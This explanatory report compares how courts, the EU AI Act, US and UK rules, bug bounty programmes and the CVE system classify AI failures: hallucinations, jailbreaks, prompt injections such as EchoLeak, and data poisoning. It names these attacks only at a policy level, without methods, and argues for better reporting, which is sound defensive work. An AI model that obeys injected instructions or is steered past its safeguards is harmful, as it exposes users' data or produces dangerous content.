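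A warning and a retrieval system may not protect the hospital in the same way. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the court expects more of services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. The account, written by lawyers, leaves open what further precautions a provider needs when a fabrication could cause death or psychological harm. A judge from the court advised the public to check AI answers against other sources. That is reasonable for somebody choosing a university, but a patient may have no other source to check a dose against.

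CTILS dates the dismissal to December 2025, which is more credible than the January 2026 date given by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, because the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was in effect. Neither side appealed. Sixth Tone calls the ruling a precedent, but it doesn't formally bind other Chinese courts. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026.

Providers have lost other cases over output. In September 2024 the same court found an AI platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement, according to Hogan Lovells. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, to train models that produced lookalikes. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that two companies behind a tool that wrote fake recommendations for a social media platform had to pay the platform 100,000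 yuan. The court in that case found that they had failed in their duty of care over both how the tool worked and what it was for. Liang concludes that courts expect more of a provider that controls the output and profits from it.

### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both accuracy and cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems. An assistant that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, but one that only books appointments probably wouldn't be.

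*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires resilience against errors and faults, and paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, including by poisoning training data. A wrong dose could therefore fall under either paragraph, depending on whether an attacker caused it, but the provider is responsible either way. This avoids a dispute over who must deal with the problem while its cause is still unknown. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that attacks and ordinary causes can both act through the model, its inputs or its training data, so identifying the cause may take a while.

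The article asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security, without a number like China's 90 percent. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but they were late. Partly for that reason, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
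| Article 50, on transparency and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on generators of intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

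A high-risk system already on the market when its rules take effect must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The 2026 regulation also refers to a simpler way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting them to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The provider must still show separately that the system's answers are accurate.

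The postponement doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats accidental disclosure of personal data as a breach. The hospital would normally have to report both the misdirected record and the copied logs to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the risk to patients was low. An invented dose isn't a breach under the GDPR because it doesn't disclose personal data.

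The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" depends on harm instead. Under the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's failure counts if it directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as death or serious harm to someone's health. A fatal dose would therefore qualify whether it came from an attacker or from the model's own error.

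### Labels, banned images and the largest models

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to add a mark to AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Companies and public bodies that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the text needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or if an editor has taken responsibility for it. In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code on how to meet these duties, which it announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

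The hospital's assistant must be clearly identified as an AI. Under the Act, someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The new bans go further, because they require some providers to prevent content rather than label it. They cover AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Whether safeguards are reasonable depends partly on foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or learn about. EU law therefore requires them to fix this kind of jailbreak, even if their bug bounty rules exclude it.

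*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to general-purpose models that the Act classes as a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It requires their providers to test them against attack, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends this protection over the model's whole life. It lists circumvention of safety measures, alongside model theft, among the risks that cybersecurity measures should take into account. Jailbreaking one of these models can therefore be a security matter under EU law even if no data leaks.

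### American law leaves most wrong answers to the courts

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, though a customer can require a company to follow it by contract. In 2024 NIST expanded its advice on secure software development to include practices for generative AI, such as protecting model weights and checking training data for signs of poisoning.

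California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but covers only developers of the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

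The definition of those incidents is narrow. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its most valuable model stolen without having to report it under that heading. The hospital's invented dose wouldn't qualify either. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

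The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act places no equivalent duty on the company whose model made the image, whereas the EU's new ban applies to that company directly. The US law covers images from any source, even an open model that no company controls, but it usually takes effect only after the victim has found the image.

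### What Britain calls security

The British government published a separate code for security, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, in January 2025. Its 13 voluntary principles run from designing a system to disposing of its data. The code covers threats such as poisoning and indirect prompt injection, rather than whether answers are true. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification and then a full European standard, EN 304 223. The hospital could ask its supplier to meet that standard, but would need a separate accuracy requirement in the contract.

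In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would give priority to serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

This distinction differs from the one in the code. The institute treats AI-generated abuse images, which are a content risk, as a security matter because they are criminal and severe. A biased summary of a patient's pain is also a content risk, but it falls outside the institute's stated focus. The new name therefore reflects the government's priorities more than the difference between security and content risks.

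### What companies accept as a security bug

Bug bounty rules show how companies classify the same problems when outsiders report them. Google's scheme is the best documented. In its first criteria for AI bugs, Google (2023) accepted attacks that extract sensitive training data but not those that extract public text. The technique might be the same in both cases, so Google was judging by the loss of confidentiality. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google later excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations and directed people to another channel. It also excluded harmful answers if the same information was already available online.

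Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. heise online's *Google* explains that the company pays for a prompt injection that the victim can't see and that changes the victim's account or a linked product. It doesn't pay for making Gemini hallucinate or look stupid. Whether an injection qualifies depends on whether it harms another person's account. News reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, oversimplified this by describing prompt injections, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, as out of scope.

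Microsoft uses a similar test. Its rules for Copilot exclude answers that are merely inaccurate or offensive, and injections that have no security effect on anyone but the attacker. EchoLeak affected other people's data, so Microsoft handled it as a vulnerability.

OpenAI and Anthropic are more willing to reward people who report jailbreaks. Besides running the safety programme that accepts some prompt injections, OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a single jailbreak that could get GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions about biological and chemical dangers. That year Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions, that could get past its filters for weapons information. It ran this offer separately from its reporting scheme for ordinary security holes. Neither company pays a bounty for an ordinary wrong answer, which users can report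 through the product's feedback controls.

### Which flaws get a CVE number

A CVE number is a public identifier for a software vulnerability, so that companies and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

A prompt injection can meet that definition. EchoLeak, for example, received the number CVE-2025-32711, even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. A dose that a model makes up doesn't meet it, because nobody has exploited anything. A jailbreak that exposes another customer's data should qualify, but one that only produces a recipe the model should have refused to give may not.

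The product's maker often decides first whether to assign a number, since the programme authorises many companies to do so for their own products. A researcher can dispute a refusal, but a company that regards jailbreaks as content risks has little reason to number them. Other companies may therefore never hear of a jailbreak method that also works on their models.

### Sensible sorting, or flaws with no owner?

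Companies have a good practical reason to keep false answers and most jailbreaks out of a bug queue, which is that they can be hard to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes staff trying to reproduce a report without knowing whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem appears only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, staff would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing the problem in 20 attempts, and would need 299 attempts for a 95 percent chance. If a flaw works half the time, as OpenAI requires for the injections it accepts, five attempts give a 97 percent chance.

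Rewards also affect what people report. If a company paid for every odd answer, it could receive as many reports as there were attempts in the public agent-hijacking contest, and the engineers reading them might miss a vulnerability that exposes everyone's files.

But a reproducibility rule can exclude dangerous flaws that are hard to confirm. OpenAI's rule would exclude an injection that works one time in ten, even though an attacker could keep sending emails until one succeeded. Google acknowledges that academics and bug hunters have consistently asked for a wider scope, and says it keeps its criteria under review.

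*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose models lack a reliable way to report them. It proposes standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every company affected. The centre matters most for jailbreaks that work on several models, since a feedback button reaches only one company.

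The critics are right about some flaws more than others. Jailbreaks that help with biological weapons have had dedicated bounties, and EU law now assigns responsibility for those that produce intimate images. Software packages invented by a model are a worse case. The model's maker may treat the false name as an ordinary hallucination. PyPI can remove a malicious package that uses the name, but it can't stop the model from recommending that name. The name probably wouldn't get a CVE number, because no product contains a flaw that an engineer can patch.

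The hospital could run into the same problem on a smaller scale. If a patient reports a wrong dose through a feedback button, the report may reach people who measure accuracy and never check whether someone planted the dose in a document. The hospital could prevent this at little cost by using a single reporting address for all failures and naming a person who keeps each case until another team accepts it.
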